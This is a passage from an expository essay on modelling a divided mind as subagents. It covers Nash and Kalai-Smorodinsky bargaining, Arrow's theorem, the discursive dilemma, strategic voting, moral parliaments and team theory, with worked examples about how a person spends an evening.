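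Petersen also wrote in the same exchange that creating an agent out of several others is not the same as creating one agent with incomplete preferences. This point may matter more for subagents. In the pizza example, a single agent with two utility functions can swap mushroom for anchovy, then anchovy for pepperoni, without objecting to the second swap. If John and David are separate people with vetoes, David has no reason to allow the second swap once they have the anchovy. John can foresee this, so he blocks the first. Looking ahead doesn't help them unless something binds David to allow the second.

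The contract argument therefore doesn't prove that any sensible agent must have complete preferences, but it still applies to a committee whose members really have interests of their own. They lose when they veto trades one at a time. John and David each care which plan is chosen, so they can't avoid the loss by picking arbitrarily among the remaining plans and have to agree on one.

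## Bargaining among the parts

Parts that must agree on a single plan face a *bargaining problem*. Every part prefers several of the plans to no agreement, but they disagree about which of these is best. In 1950 John Nash proposed a way to pick one. His method uses only the expected utilities that the parts can reach, including by tossing a coin to choose between plans, and the *disagreement point*, which is what each part gets if they fail to agree.

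### Nash's product

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list Nash's four axioms, which amount to the following:

- *Scale invariance*: changing the zero or the unit of a part's utility scale doesn't change the agreement.
- *Pareto optimality*: the agreement lies on the Pareto frontier.
- *Symmetry*: if the parts could swap places without changing the problem, they end up with equal utilities.
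- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing a plan that the parts would not have chosen makes no difference.

Only one solution satisfies all four. If two parts have utilities u₁ and u₂, and would get d₁ and d₂ without an agreement, they choose the plan with the highest value of

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

ignoring plans that leave either part worse off than disagreement.

In the evening example, suppose the person dithers until bedtime if Work and Rest can't agree, and that dithering is worth 0 to both. If the person works with probability p and otherwise rests, the product of their expected utilities is 10p × 8(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. The parts therefore agree on a fair coin, which is worth 5 to Work and 4 to Rest. No weighted sum of their utilities would rank the coin above both working and resting.

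To see why the axioms lead to the product, we can choose utility scales that put disagreement at (0, 0) and the plan with the highest product at (1, 1). Then no available plan has utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parts could mix a small chance of it into the plan at (1, 1), which would raise the sum. If the chance were small enough, this would also raise the product, which is impossible because the plan at (1, 1) already has the highest product.

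In a larger hypothetical problem, the parts could reach every pair of non-negative utilities that add up to at most 2. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, they would agree on (1, 1). The real problem lacks some of these pairs but includes (1, 1), so by the fourth axiom the parts agree on (1, 1) there too.

The fourth axiom is open to dispute. Suppose a deadline forces the person to work with probability at least one half. The fair coin is still available, so Nash's solution doesn't change. But the coin is now the best Rest can hope for, while Work can still hope for 10. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) mentions the suggestion that bargainers should take such changes in their aspirations into account.

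In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the fourth axiom with *monotonicity*. In one common form, it requires that if new plans become available without changing the best that either part could hope for, neither part loses. Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose the person could read for work in the bath, which is worth 7.5 to Work and 6 to Rest. Nash's solution selects this plan because it has the highest product, 45. If the person then discovers a plan worth 10 to Work and 5.6 to Rest, the solution switches to it because its product is 56, and Rest loses 0.4 even though the person has more options.

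Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each part the same fraction of the most it could gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the original evening example, each part gets half of its maximum, so they again choose the fair coin. Under the deadline, Rest's maximum falls from 8 to 4. The person then works with probability 2/3, and each part gets two thirds of its maximum.

### When the parts can't agree

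The choice of a fair coin depends on what happens without an agreement. The table shows Nash's solution for four possible habits:

| Without an agreement, the person | Disagreement point | Chance of working under Nash's solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| dithers | (0, 0) | 50% | (5, 4) |
| does half of each | (4, 3) | 51.25% | (5.125, 3.9) |
| scrolls on a phone | (0, 4) | 25% | (2.5, 6) |
| rests | (0, 8) | 0% | (0, 8) |

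Rest does better when the habit suits it, because it loses less if bargaining breaks down. In the last row, Rest can't gain anything, so the result is the same as for a veto committee that starts on the sofa.

We could in principle observe such habits, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt study a case where there may be nothing to observe. They treat a person who is unsure which moral theory is true as a set of theories that bargain with each other, each weighted by the person's credence, or degree of belief, in it. The bargaining is only a metaphor, so there is no fact about what would happen if it failed. They therefore look for whichever disagreement point, or assumed outcome if bargaining fails, leads to sensible advice. They consider giving each theory the worst result available to it, drawing lots to choose a theory that decides alone, and using a fixed default such as doing nothing.

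A drawback of using each theory's worst result as the disagreement point is that adding an option nobody wants can change the bargain. Suppose the person could also go to a loud party, worth −10 to Work and 0 to Rest. The party moves the disagreement point from (0, 0) to (−10, 0). The product becomes (10p + 10) × 8(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0, so the person rests all evening. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that we can avoid this by considering only the worst results on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the party.

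Kaczmarek and colleagues base the disagreement point on property rights. Each theory owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to its credence, and can spend that share as it likes. If Work and Rest each own half of the evening, the disagreement point is half an evening of work and half an evening of rest, as in the second row of the table.

Theories that each control part of a budget sometimes do much better by cooperating. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is giving away her savings and is equally torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If each theory spends half the money on its own cause, one funds a fertility programme, the other funds a contraception programme, and the two cancel out. Both theories would rather spend all the money on malaria nets, which is the Nash bargaining solution.

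Property rights are harder to apply to choices that can't be divided. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory a lottery ticket. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires them to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. Under the lottery, they would push him with 10% probability. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is plausible. Their alternative is to take whichever action the lottery is most likely to select.

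### Counting a part twice

Suppose we describe Rest as two parts, one that wants to rest the body and one that wants to rest the mind, each with Rest's utilities. The product is now 10p × 8(1 − p) × 8(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/3. The person works with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2, although only our description has changed. This is a serious problem for a theory of minds, because there is no agreed way to count a mind's parts.

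Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid it by using a version of Nash's solution with weights as exponents:

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂.

If Rest has a weight of 1/2, its two copies get 1/4 each. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the copies together have the same influence that Rest had before. If the disagreement point is (0, 0) and Work has weight w, the person works with probability w.

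Credences supply the weights for moral theories. Work and Rest have no credences attached to them, so we still have to decide how much each part should count. But unlike the weights in Harsanyi's sum, the exponents keep their meaning when we change the unit of a part's utility scale.

Splitting Rest into two copies doesn't change Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, because both copies get the same fraction of the same maximum. But for the same reason, a hundred different parts with Rest's preferences would have no more influence than one.

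### One bargain or several

The result also depends on which decisions the parts bargain over. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also choose between two ways to donate a million dollars. She is equally torn between a utilitarian theory, under which the donation matters most, and a common-sense theory, under which the killing matters most. The table gives the value of each combination of choices under the utilitarian theory, then under the common-sense theory.

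| | Let two die | Kill one |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduce the risk of human extinction** | 9, 9 | 10, −10 |
| **Support local homeless people** | −10, 10 | −9, −9 |

The theories disagree about each decision, so bargaining over the two separately leads to two coin tosses, with an expected value of 0 for each theory. If they bargain over both decisions at once, each theory can concede the one where it has less at stake. Jenny then lets two people die and gives the money to reduce the risk of extinction, which is worth 9 to each theory.

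The same thing can happen with evenings. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of evening, on which work achieves 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units, while rest is always worth 1. Both parts get nothing if they disagree. If they bargain each evening separately, they toss a coin, and over five evenings, one of each kind, Work expects 7.5 and Rest 2.5. If they bargain over all five together, the person works on the two most productive evenings and rests on the other three, so Work gets 9 and Rest gets 3.

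Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a problem, because any choice of scope short of a whole life seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the bargain should cover the plans the agent can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both questions at once, but nobody can settle every choice for the rest of their life. This limit is reasonable, but it means two people with the same parts may spend tonight differently because one can plan further ahead.

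Another objection is that Nash's solution does not favour compromise over a lottery. In one example, James wants to divide a donation between two charities, and each of two moral theories values only the money that goes to the charity it favours. Nash's solution permits him to split the money, but it equally permits a coin toss for the whole sum, because each theory assigns both options the same expected utility. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be equally happy to toss a coin. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one way of maximising expected moral value. In the published version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they find it neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

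### Bargaining with rankings alone

de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, explain why people like compromises without using utilities at all. In their model, two selves rank a finite list of options, with no ties. Each self scores an option by counting how many others on the list it ranks lower. The person then chooses the option whose lower score is highest.

| Option | Work's score | Rest's score | Lower score |
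|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Resting | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Half-and-half | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The person therefore does half of each. Another name for the rule is *fallback bargaining*, because the selves can also reach the answer by lowering their demands. They first look for an option that both rank first, then for one that both rank in their top two, and so on.

The selves can reach a compromise without a referee by playing a game that de Clippel and Eliaz describe. The selves take turns proposing an option, and rejecting an option eliminates it. Suppose Work proposes half-and-half. If Rest rejects it, only working and resting remain, and Rest has to propose one of them. Work will accept if Rest proposes working and refuse if Rest proposes resting, so the person will work either way. Rest foresees this and accepts half-and-half. Work can't do better by proposing to work all evening,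 because Rest would reject that and Work would still end up with half-and-half.

Both selves would still prefer a fair coin to half-and-half. If we add the coin to the list, each self ranks it second of four, and it wins. So the rule selects half-and-half only when the coin isn't on the list, which may be usual for people who never think of tossing one. But the result also depends on what else is on the list. If we also add lotteries with a 60%, 70% and 80% chance of working, the 60% lottery wins. Whoever draws up the list can therefore influence what the person does, much as a manager would.

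This sensitivity is what de Clippel and Eliaz want to explain. Suppose apartment A has better schools nearby and apartment B is closer to work. In typical experiments, about half of the subjects choose each. Researchers then add a third apartment, C:

- In the *attraction effect*, C is worse than B in both respects but still closer to work than A. Most people now choose B. In the model, B beats A on distance and C on both criteria, so its lower score rises from 0 to 1, while A still comes last on distance.
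- In the *compromise effect*, C is even closer to work than B but has even worse schools. Most people again choose B, which is now second on both criteria, while A and C each come last on one.

An agent with a single ranking that is indifferent between A and B has no reason to drop A when C appears.

The first theorem in *Reason-based choice* shows that the fallback rule is the only one that satisfies five axioms and some regularity conditions. The regularity conditions require the rule to ignore the names of the options, treat the two selves alike and consider only how they rank the available options. The rule may leave several acceptable choices, and the axioms are:

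- *Efficiency*: an option is not acceptable if both selves prefer another available one.
- *Attraction*: if we add an option that both selves rank below some acceptable choice, the acceptable choices are now exactly the old ones that both selves rank above the new option.
- *No better compromise*: if two options are acceptable, no available option lies between them in both rankings.
- *Removing an alternative*: if we remove an option that wasn't the only acceptable choice, at least one of the old acceptable choices remains acceptable.
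- *Symmetry*: if two options are acceptable and removing some third option would rule out one of them, then removing some third option would also rule out the other.

The proof starts with short lists. If there are two options and the selves agree, efficiency determines the choice. If they disagree, the regularity conditions force a tie, because nothing distinguishes the options except their names and which self prefers which. If there are three options and the selves disagree about every pair, one option lies between the other two, and the axioms select it. De Clippel and Eliaz then show that if the axioms lead to the fallback rule for short lists, they still do when we add one more option.

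None of the axioms is redundant. A rule that adds the two scores instead of taking the lower one satisfies every axiom except "no better compromise". In the evening example, every option would then total 2, and the compromise effect would disappear. If we instead deleted all inefficient options before applying the fallback rule, we would violate the "attraction" axiom and lose the attraction effect.

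Observers usually see a person's choices but not the rankings behind them. The second theorem describes what choices must look like if two selves bargain in this way. If a person accepts only x when offered x and y, we infer that both selves prefer x. If the person would accept either, we infer that the selves disagree. An option is a *revealed compromise* between two others if the selves disagree about every pair of the three but the person accepts only that option when offered all three.

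The choices fit the model exactly when they satisfy the five axioms, restated in these terms, and three more conditions. First, if both selves prefer x to y and y to z, they must both prefer x to z. Second, if they disagree about every pair among three options, one of the three must be a revealed compromise. Third, suppose we add a new option to a set made up of a revealed compromise and the two options on either side of it. If the new option becomes the only acceptable choice, both selves must prefer it to the compromise.

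Suppose a person can work, rest, do half of each or take a walk, and would accept either option from any pair of these. They choose half-and-half when the only options are that, working and resting, but choose the walk from any list of three or more that includes it. Under the model, the first choice puts half-and-half between working and resting. The other choices put the walk both between working and half-and-half and between half-and-half and resting. No two rankings allow all of this, so the model is false of that person.

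Passing the test doesn't show that a person has two selves, because someone with a single ranking also passes. The test also requires knowing every option a person would accept. The experiments mostly show how groups of people split between the options, and de Clippel and Eliaz apply their axioms to a representative decision-maker who stands for the majority of subjects.

### Keeping a fair agreement

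Nash's formula picks a plan for a single bargaining problem. Scott Garrabrant proposes that a composite agent use such a product to compare lotteries in general, and calls this *geometric rationality*. The agent calculates each part's expected utility, raises it to the power of the part's weight and multiplies the results, which gives a weighted geometric average. *unpacking geometric rationality* constructs such an agent step by step. An agent with only one part maximises expected utility as usual, but an agent with several may prefer a coin toss to either of its possible outcomes, which violates independence.

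Garrabrant thinks independence is the mistake, and illustrates this with a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. If it falls through, they will move to Atlanta or Boston. Suppose the couple weight their interests equally and have these utilities:

| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
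| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If California were impossible, they would choose Boston. But if they have an 80% chance of being able to move to California, and Boston is their second option, Alice expects 2 and Bob 8.8, with a product of 17.6. With Atlanta as the second option, Alice expects 2.2 and Bob 8.4, with a product of about 18.5. They therefore choose Atlanta, since Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants. This violates independence, because the 80% chance of California is part of both plans and so shouldn't affect how Atlanta compares with Boston.

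The obvious objection is that they won't keep to the plan. Once the offer falls through, the products are 6 for Atlanta and 8 for Boston, so the couple would pay to switch to a city they could have chosen for free. The problem is worse in the evening example. If the person can toss again, they will never stop, like the agent in the reply to Diamond. If they can't toss again, they will switch to half-and-half however the coin lands, because working and resting both have a product of 0. They will do this even though both parts preferred the toss.

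Garrabrant replies that the couple should follow the policy that looked best before they heard the news, rather than recalculate as if California had never been possible. Epstein and Segal recommend the same attitude to a society that has already tossed its coin. Following that policy protects the couple from paying to switch, but only if Bob accepts Atlanta because of a job he didn't get. We can use the product to explain why the plan was fair to Bob, but it doesn't force him to keep his side.

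The couple could also keep the plan without giving up independence, by using the product only to set weights and then choosing by the weighted sum. Nash's proof shows that the plan with the highest product also has the highest weighted sum if we divide each person's utility by what that person expects from the plan. Here, a unit of Alice's utility counts about 3.8 times as much as a unit of Bob's. If the couple fix these weights before they hear about the job, Atlanta scores about 13.5 and Boston about 11.6, and the news doesn't change this.

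This works less well for the evening. The corresponding weights make working and resting equally good, so the person has no reason to obey the coin or to overrule it.

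## Voting among the parts

Voting requires less of the parts than bargaining. It can work with rankings alone, and it produces a result even if the parts never reach an agreement. With two parts, majority voting settles very little, because Work and Rest tie whenever they disagree. Suppose, then, that the person has a third part, Company, which wants to see friends, and that the parts rank three possible evenings like this:

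| Part | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | working | resting | going out |
| Rest | resting | going out | working |
| Company | going out | working | resting |

Suppose three parts of a person vote on whether to spend the evening working, resting or going out. Working beats resting, resting beats going out, and going out beats working, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the person compares two options and then puts the winner up against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose how the person spends the evening.

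### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the five conditions in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings the voters have.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking of all the options, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
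- *Weak Pareto*: if every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two. (Nash's axiom of the same name is a different condition, about removing options.)

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options, no rule satisfies all five.

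We can see why with just Work and Rest. Suppose the person sides with Work whenever Work prefers working to half-and-half and Rest prefers the opposite. Let Work rank working first, half-and-half second and resting third, and let Rest rank half-and-half first, resting second and working third. The person prefers working to half-and-half because they side with Work, and half-and-half to resting because both parts do. By transitivity, they prefer working to resting, although Rest disagrees. By independence, they must then side with Work whenever Work prefers working to resting and Rest prefers the opposite. Similar steps extend this to every other pair of options, which makes Work a dictator. If the person treats the first disagreement as a tie, the same steps still make Work a dictator. If they side with Rest, Rest becomes the dictator.

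### May's marriage partners

The mathematician Kenneth May suspected that people produce cycles when they judge options by several criteria. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, describes how May tested this by asking 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners:

| Partner | Intelligence | Beauty | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | highest | lowest | middle |
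| y | middle | highest | lowest |
| z | lowest | middle | highest |

The students saw the partners only in pairs, at different times, and had to choose one of each pair. Seventeen of them (27%) chose x over y, y over z and z over x. Each of these choices favours the partner who is better on two of the three criteria, so May (1954) concluded that these students had in effect taken a majority vote among the criteria. He argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that utility theory therefore can't describe people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately.

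Some critics blamed the result on students being unable to express indifference. A student who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, which is close to May's 27%. But only half of those cycles would go in the direction that majority voting predicts, and all 17 of May's did. The other 45 students chose consistently, perhaps because one criterion mattered more to them than the others.

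In 1957, the sociologist Arnold Rose found less support for cycles. Rose asked 74 students to compare every pair from a list of 13 crimes and say which was more serious, then repeated the test two months later. There were 341 cycles the first time, but more than 90% didn't recur, and Rose attributed those to carelessness. However, May chose the partners to set criteria against each other, and Rose didn't choose the crimes that way.

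Later work is also mixed. *Transitive Mate Preferences* found that models without cycles better explained people's choices between romantic partners. But Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries for which cycles can be the most common pattern. People seem to produce cycles mainly when the options are built to provoke them. Even then, the criteria need not be subagents, since an undivided person who counts advantages would make the same choices.

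### Arrow's conditions inside one person

In 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to an individual decision-maker. Their chapter is named after Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. How much the theorem should worry a person divided in this way depends on whether they have reason to meet Arrow's conditions.

Unrestricted domain makes sense for a society that has to choose a voting rule before it knows what its members will want. The philosopher Susan Hurley denied that it makes sense for a person weighing moral values. Her *Natural Reasons* compares conflicts between people with conflicts inside one person, and one difference is that a person can change their mind, while a value ranks any given options in only one way. The proof above needs Rest to have a second ranking, because it has Rest prefer half-and-half to resting, while in the evening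 example Rest likes resting best.

This objection is weaker if the parts are agents. The part that wants rest might well prefer half-and-half after a day in bed, and the person would still need a way to decide. In *Pluralism, Intransitivity, Incoherence* (2009), Edmundson adds that Hurley's argument doesn't rule out cycles among values themselves, and sees no good reason to be confident that values are transitive.

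Arrow's restriction to rankings is easier to doubt. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's, so his rules can't use the strength of anyone's preferences. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's theorem still holds when each voter has a utility scale, unless we can also compare the scales. Such comparisons may be easier inside one person, who can often tell that tonight's tiredness matters more than tonight's deadline. If so, the person can avoid the theorem by using a weighted sum of the parts' utilities. But this judgement may just be the person's overall preference, which is what the rule was supposed to produce.

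A rougher comparison would be enough. Suppose the three parts grade each evening on a shared scale, and the person ranks the evenings by their middle grade:

| Evening | Work | Rest | Company | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | excellent | terrible | acceptable | acceptable |
| Resting | poor | excellent | poor | poor |
| Going out | terrible | good | excellent | good |

The parts' rankings are the same as before, but the cycle is gone and the person goes out. With an odd number of voters, this rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. But it requires the parts to mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards can differ widely, a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

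Non-dictatorship, which requires that no part always gets its way, is also less compelling inside one person than in a society, where a dictator would be unjust. A person who always puts conscience first isn't obviously irrational. The condition does allow some parts to have more votes than others. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* proves a similar result for preferences with several dimensions, in which one dimension has to dominate, and proposes ranking the dimensions in a hierarchy. *Plural identities and preference formation* considers parts that leave some options unranked. Under slightly modified conditions, the person then adopts the dominant part's preferences and also leaves unranked any options that part doesn't rank.

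A dictator in Arrow's sense need not be in charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of whichever other member is closest to him. The two of them form a majority, so Zelig wins every vote. He counts as a dictator, although he influences nobody and has no preferences of his own. Similarly, if one part of a person always gets its way, an observer can't conclude that this part is in charge.

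The person could instead weaken the requirement of a social ordering, so that strict preference has to be transitive but indifference doesn't. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, if Arrow's other conditions hold, the result is an oligarchy, a group of voters whose strict preferences prevail when they all agree, and each of whom can veto a strict preference opposite to their own.

### Voting on what is true

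The parts may also have to vote on facts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use the example of a court that must find a defendant liable exactly when there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Three judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
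| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

In the *discursive dilemma*, each judge on a court is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The court therefore can't follow the majority on every question and still be consistent.

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that accept any combination of rational judgements from the members and satisfy two conditions. *Anonymity* means that it doesn't matter who holds which view. *Systematicity* means that the group treats all propositions alike and decides each only by the members' judgements on it. If the agenda includes two separate propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction, no such rule can guarantee that the group's judgements are complete, consistent and closed under logical consequence.

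The court example shows why. Two judges accept that there was a contract, two accept that there was a breach, and two accept that the defendant isn't liable. Anonymity and systematicity require the court to treat these three propositions alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to hold that there was no contract and no breach but that the defendant is liable, which is also a contradiction.

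List and Pettit conclude that a group can be rational only by sometimes being less responsive to its members. They discuss four practical ways to do this, each with a cost:

- The members can deliberate until their views are similar enough for majority voting to work, but they may not converge.
- They can give one person the authority to decide, or to step in when the votes conflict. This makes that person a manager.
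- They can vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows. The court would then find the defendant liable.
- They can accept only propositions with very strong support. In the court's case, this means that all three judges must agree, so it would reach no verdict.

Voting on the premises can lead a group to a conclusion that none of its members hold. For example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device works, and they can afford the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the purchase. But each condition has majority support, so the group gives up the pay rise against everyone's wishes. We can explain this decision by how the votes were combined, without a manager or a member who wanted it.

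The obvious objection is to systematicity, which List and Pettit call the more controversial condition. A court has good reason to treat premises and conclusions differently. But members may disagree about which propositions are premises. For example, an employee who is sure the pay cut would be a mistake may take this as evidence that one of the three conditions for it fails. Whoever decides what counts as a premise can determine the result.

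The dilemma also arises when a group votes on one question at a time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes may commit it to an answer that most members reject.

### Parts that misreport

Voting on the premises also gives the judges a reason to lie. Judge 1 thinks the defendant isn't liable, but voting honestly on the premises leads to the opposite verdict. If Judge 1 falsely denies that there was a contract, that premise loses its majority and the defendant is found not liable.

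A procedure is *incentive-compatible* if each part does best by reporting its preferences truthfully. Adding up reported utilities fails this test. In the evening example, an equal-weight sum gives working a total of 10 and resting a total of 8. If Rest reports 12 for resting instead of 8, the person rests. Work can respond by reporting 13 for working, and soon the reported numbers no longer measure either part's preferences.

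Voters can still gain by misreporting their preferences when they are asked only for rankings. When critics pointed this out about the Borda count, Jean-Charles de Borda is said to have replied that his method was meant for honest people. Under this method, a voter's ranking of four options gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Suppose one voter ranks them A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. But if the first voter moves B to last place, B's total falls to 9 and A wins.

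Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that almost every voting rule sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences. Their theorem covers rules that pick a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and the voters can have any rankings, such a rule is incentive-compatible (never rewards misreporting) only if one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins. Majority voting between two options is incentive-compatible and has no dictator, but the person with the free evening has three options.

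This theorem matters for a firm, whose departments can exaggerate their needs, but it is less clear that it matters for a mind. A subagent that wants rest can lie only if it has some control over the signals it sends. If the wish for rest is just a feeling of a certain strength, nothing in it could decide to exaggerate.

### Drawing a ballot

Using chance is one way around the theorem. In *random ballot voting*, each part writes down one option, and the person draws a ballot at random and takes the option on it. A part's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it determines the whole evening. So each part does best by writing down its favourite, whatever the others write. If Work and Rest have one ballot each, the person is equally likely to work or rest.

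However, honest voters miss good compromises. Suppose half-and-half were worth 9 to Work and 7 to Rest. Both would much prefer it to the coin toss, which is worth 5 to Work and 4 to Rest, but each would write down its favourite instead.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) describe a *moral parliament* in which each moral theory's delegates hold seats in proportion to a person's credence in that theory. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Because every vote changes the odds, even a small minority has something to offer in the bargaining.

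In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her credences are 40% in a theory that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in one that forbids pork. Newberry and Ord expect the theories' delegates to agree on the curry, because none of them strongly objects to it.

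This seems doubtful if dinner is the only thing at stake. The human-welfare delegates rank the pie first and the curry last, since Kira would enjoy it least. If they agreed to the curry, they would give up a 40% chance of the pie and get nothing in return. They might agree if the other delegates offered them a concession on a later decision.

Once the parts bargain, they no longer have to vote honestly, and threats become useful. Suppose the loud party (−10 for Work, 0 for Rest) is an option again, and we add a second option, an hour's work before an early night (3 for Work, 7 for Rest). Work would normally refuse the second option, because it expects 5 from the coin toss. But if Rest threatens to vote for the party, which it doesn't want, Work can expect only 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 from the toss, so it does better to accept the second option. Rest then gets 7 instead of 4.

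Newberry and Ord also worry that the lottery could select an option with almost no support. They suggest that the delegates bargain and vote as if the lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes then wins. They admit that real delegates would realize the lottery won't decide, but point out that we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't.

They claim that this still protects minorities, but it does so only when the parts can find a compromise they prefer to the lottery. If Work has 51% of the delegates and the options are the original three evenings, both parts prefer the lottery they expect to half-and-half, so each votes for its favourite. The person then works every evening, whereas under a real lottery they would rest on almost half of them.

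## Teams that share a goal but not their information

Bargaining and voting are for parts that want different things, but parts that want the same thing can still choose badly together if each knows something the others don't. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) chose to study this particularly simple kind of organisation first, and he later developed the theory with Roy Radner. Radner (2018) defines a *team* as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may base them on different information.

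Suppose Work and Rest now have the same utility function. Work still controls the first half of the evening and Rest the second. There is a deadline with probability one half, and only Work knows whether there is one. Independently, the person is ill with probability one half, and only Rest can tell. Both parts value the evening like this:

| Situation | Working | Resting | Half-and-half |
|---|---|---|---|
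| Deadline and healthy | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Any other situation | 0 | 6 | 2 |

A single agent who knew both facts would work in the first situation and rest in the other three. Since all four situations are equally likely, its expected utility would be (10 + 6 + 6 + 6)/4 = 7.

Work and Rest can't do this without talking. Each needs a rule that turns what it observes into an action. The best team plan is the pair of rules r₁ and r₂ with the highest value of

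E[u(r₁(y₁), r₂(y₂), s)],

where s is the situation, y₁ and y₂ are what the two members observe, and u is their shared utility function. Here, Work should work when there is a deadline, and Rest should work when the person is healthy. This gives (10 + 2 + 2 + 6)/4 = 5. If there is a deadline and the person is ill, they do half of each, although both parts would prefer a full evening of rest. So a person can settle for half-and-half without any conflict between the parts.

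A weaker condition is that no member can improve the plan by changing only its own rule. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) calls such a plan *person-by-person optimal*. Always resting meets this condition, with an expected utility of 4.5. If only one part switches to its rule in the best plan, expected utility falls to 4, and switching to any other rule lowers it further. They can reach 5 only if both switch to their rules in the best plan.

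Radner proved that a person-by-person optimal plan is also the best plan under certain conditions. The main one is, roughly, that the payoff from a compromise between two actions is never lower than the average of their payoffs. The evening doesn't meet this condition because the half-and-half compromise is worth only 2. If the payoff is also quadratic and all uncertain quantities follow normal distributions, each member's best action is a constant plus a fixed multiple of each thing that member observes.

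Communication would help. If Work could tell Rest about the deadline before the second half, they could expect 6, and if they exchanged both facts at the start, they could expect 7. But talking takes time, and if the exchange used up a third of the evening's value, they could expect only 4.67, less than if they had acted at once on what each knew. Marschak and Radner studied this choice between timely and complete information, as *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) recounts.

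A team can have a manager who has none of its members' information. Pratt and Zeckhauser, in *Incentive-based decentralization*, describe a central authority that works out in advance how each member should act on any information that member might receive. The members have no reason to disobey, because they share the authority's goal. Once the members have their rules, the authority doesn't have to be there when they act.

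### Asking what we should do

Members who have no such authority must work out the plan for themselves, and their choice can be hard to justify even when they have the same information. Jørgensen and colleagues' two agents could get stuck in the *Hi-Lo game*. Two players who can't communicate each get 2 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo, and 0 otherwise, so both choosing Lo is person-by-person optimal.

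Almost everyone chooses Hi, but standard game theory doesn't explain why. Under the theory, a player has reason to choose Hi only if they have reason to expect the other to choose it, and the other player is in the same position. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, reject the argument that a player should choose Hi by assuming the other is equally likely to choose either option, which makes Hi worth 1 and Lo worth 0.5. The other player could reason in the same way and would then choose Hi for certain, which contradicts the assumption. Caring about each other doesn't help the players either, because they always get equal payoffs, so any weighted average of the two payoffs gives the same game.

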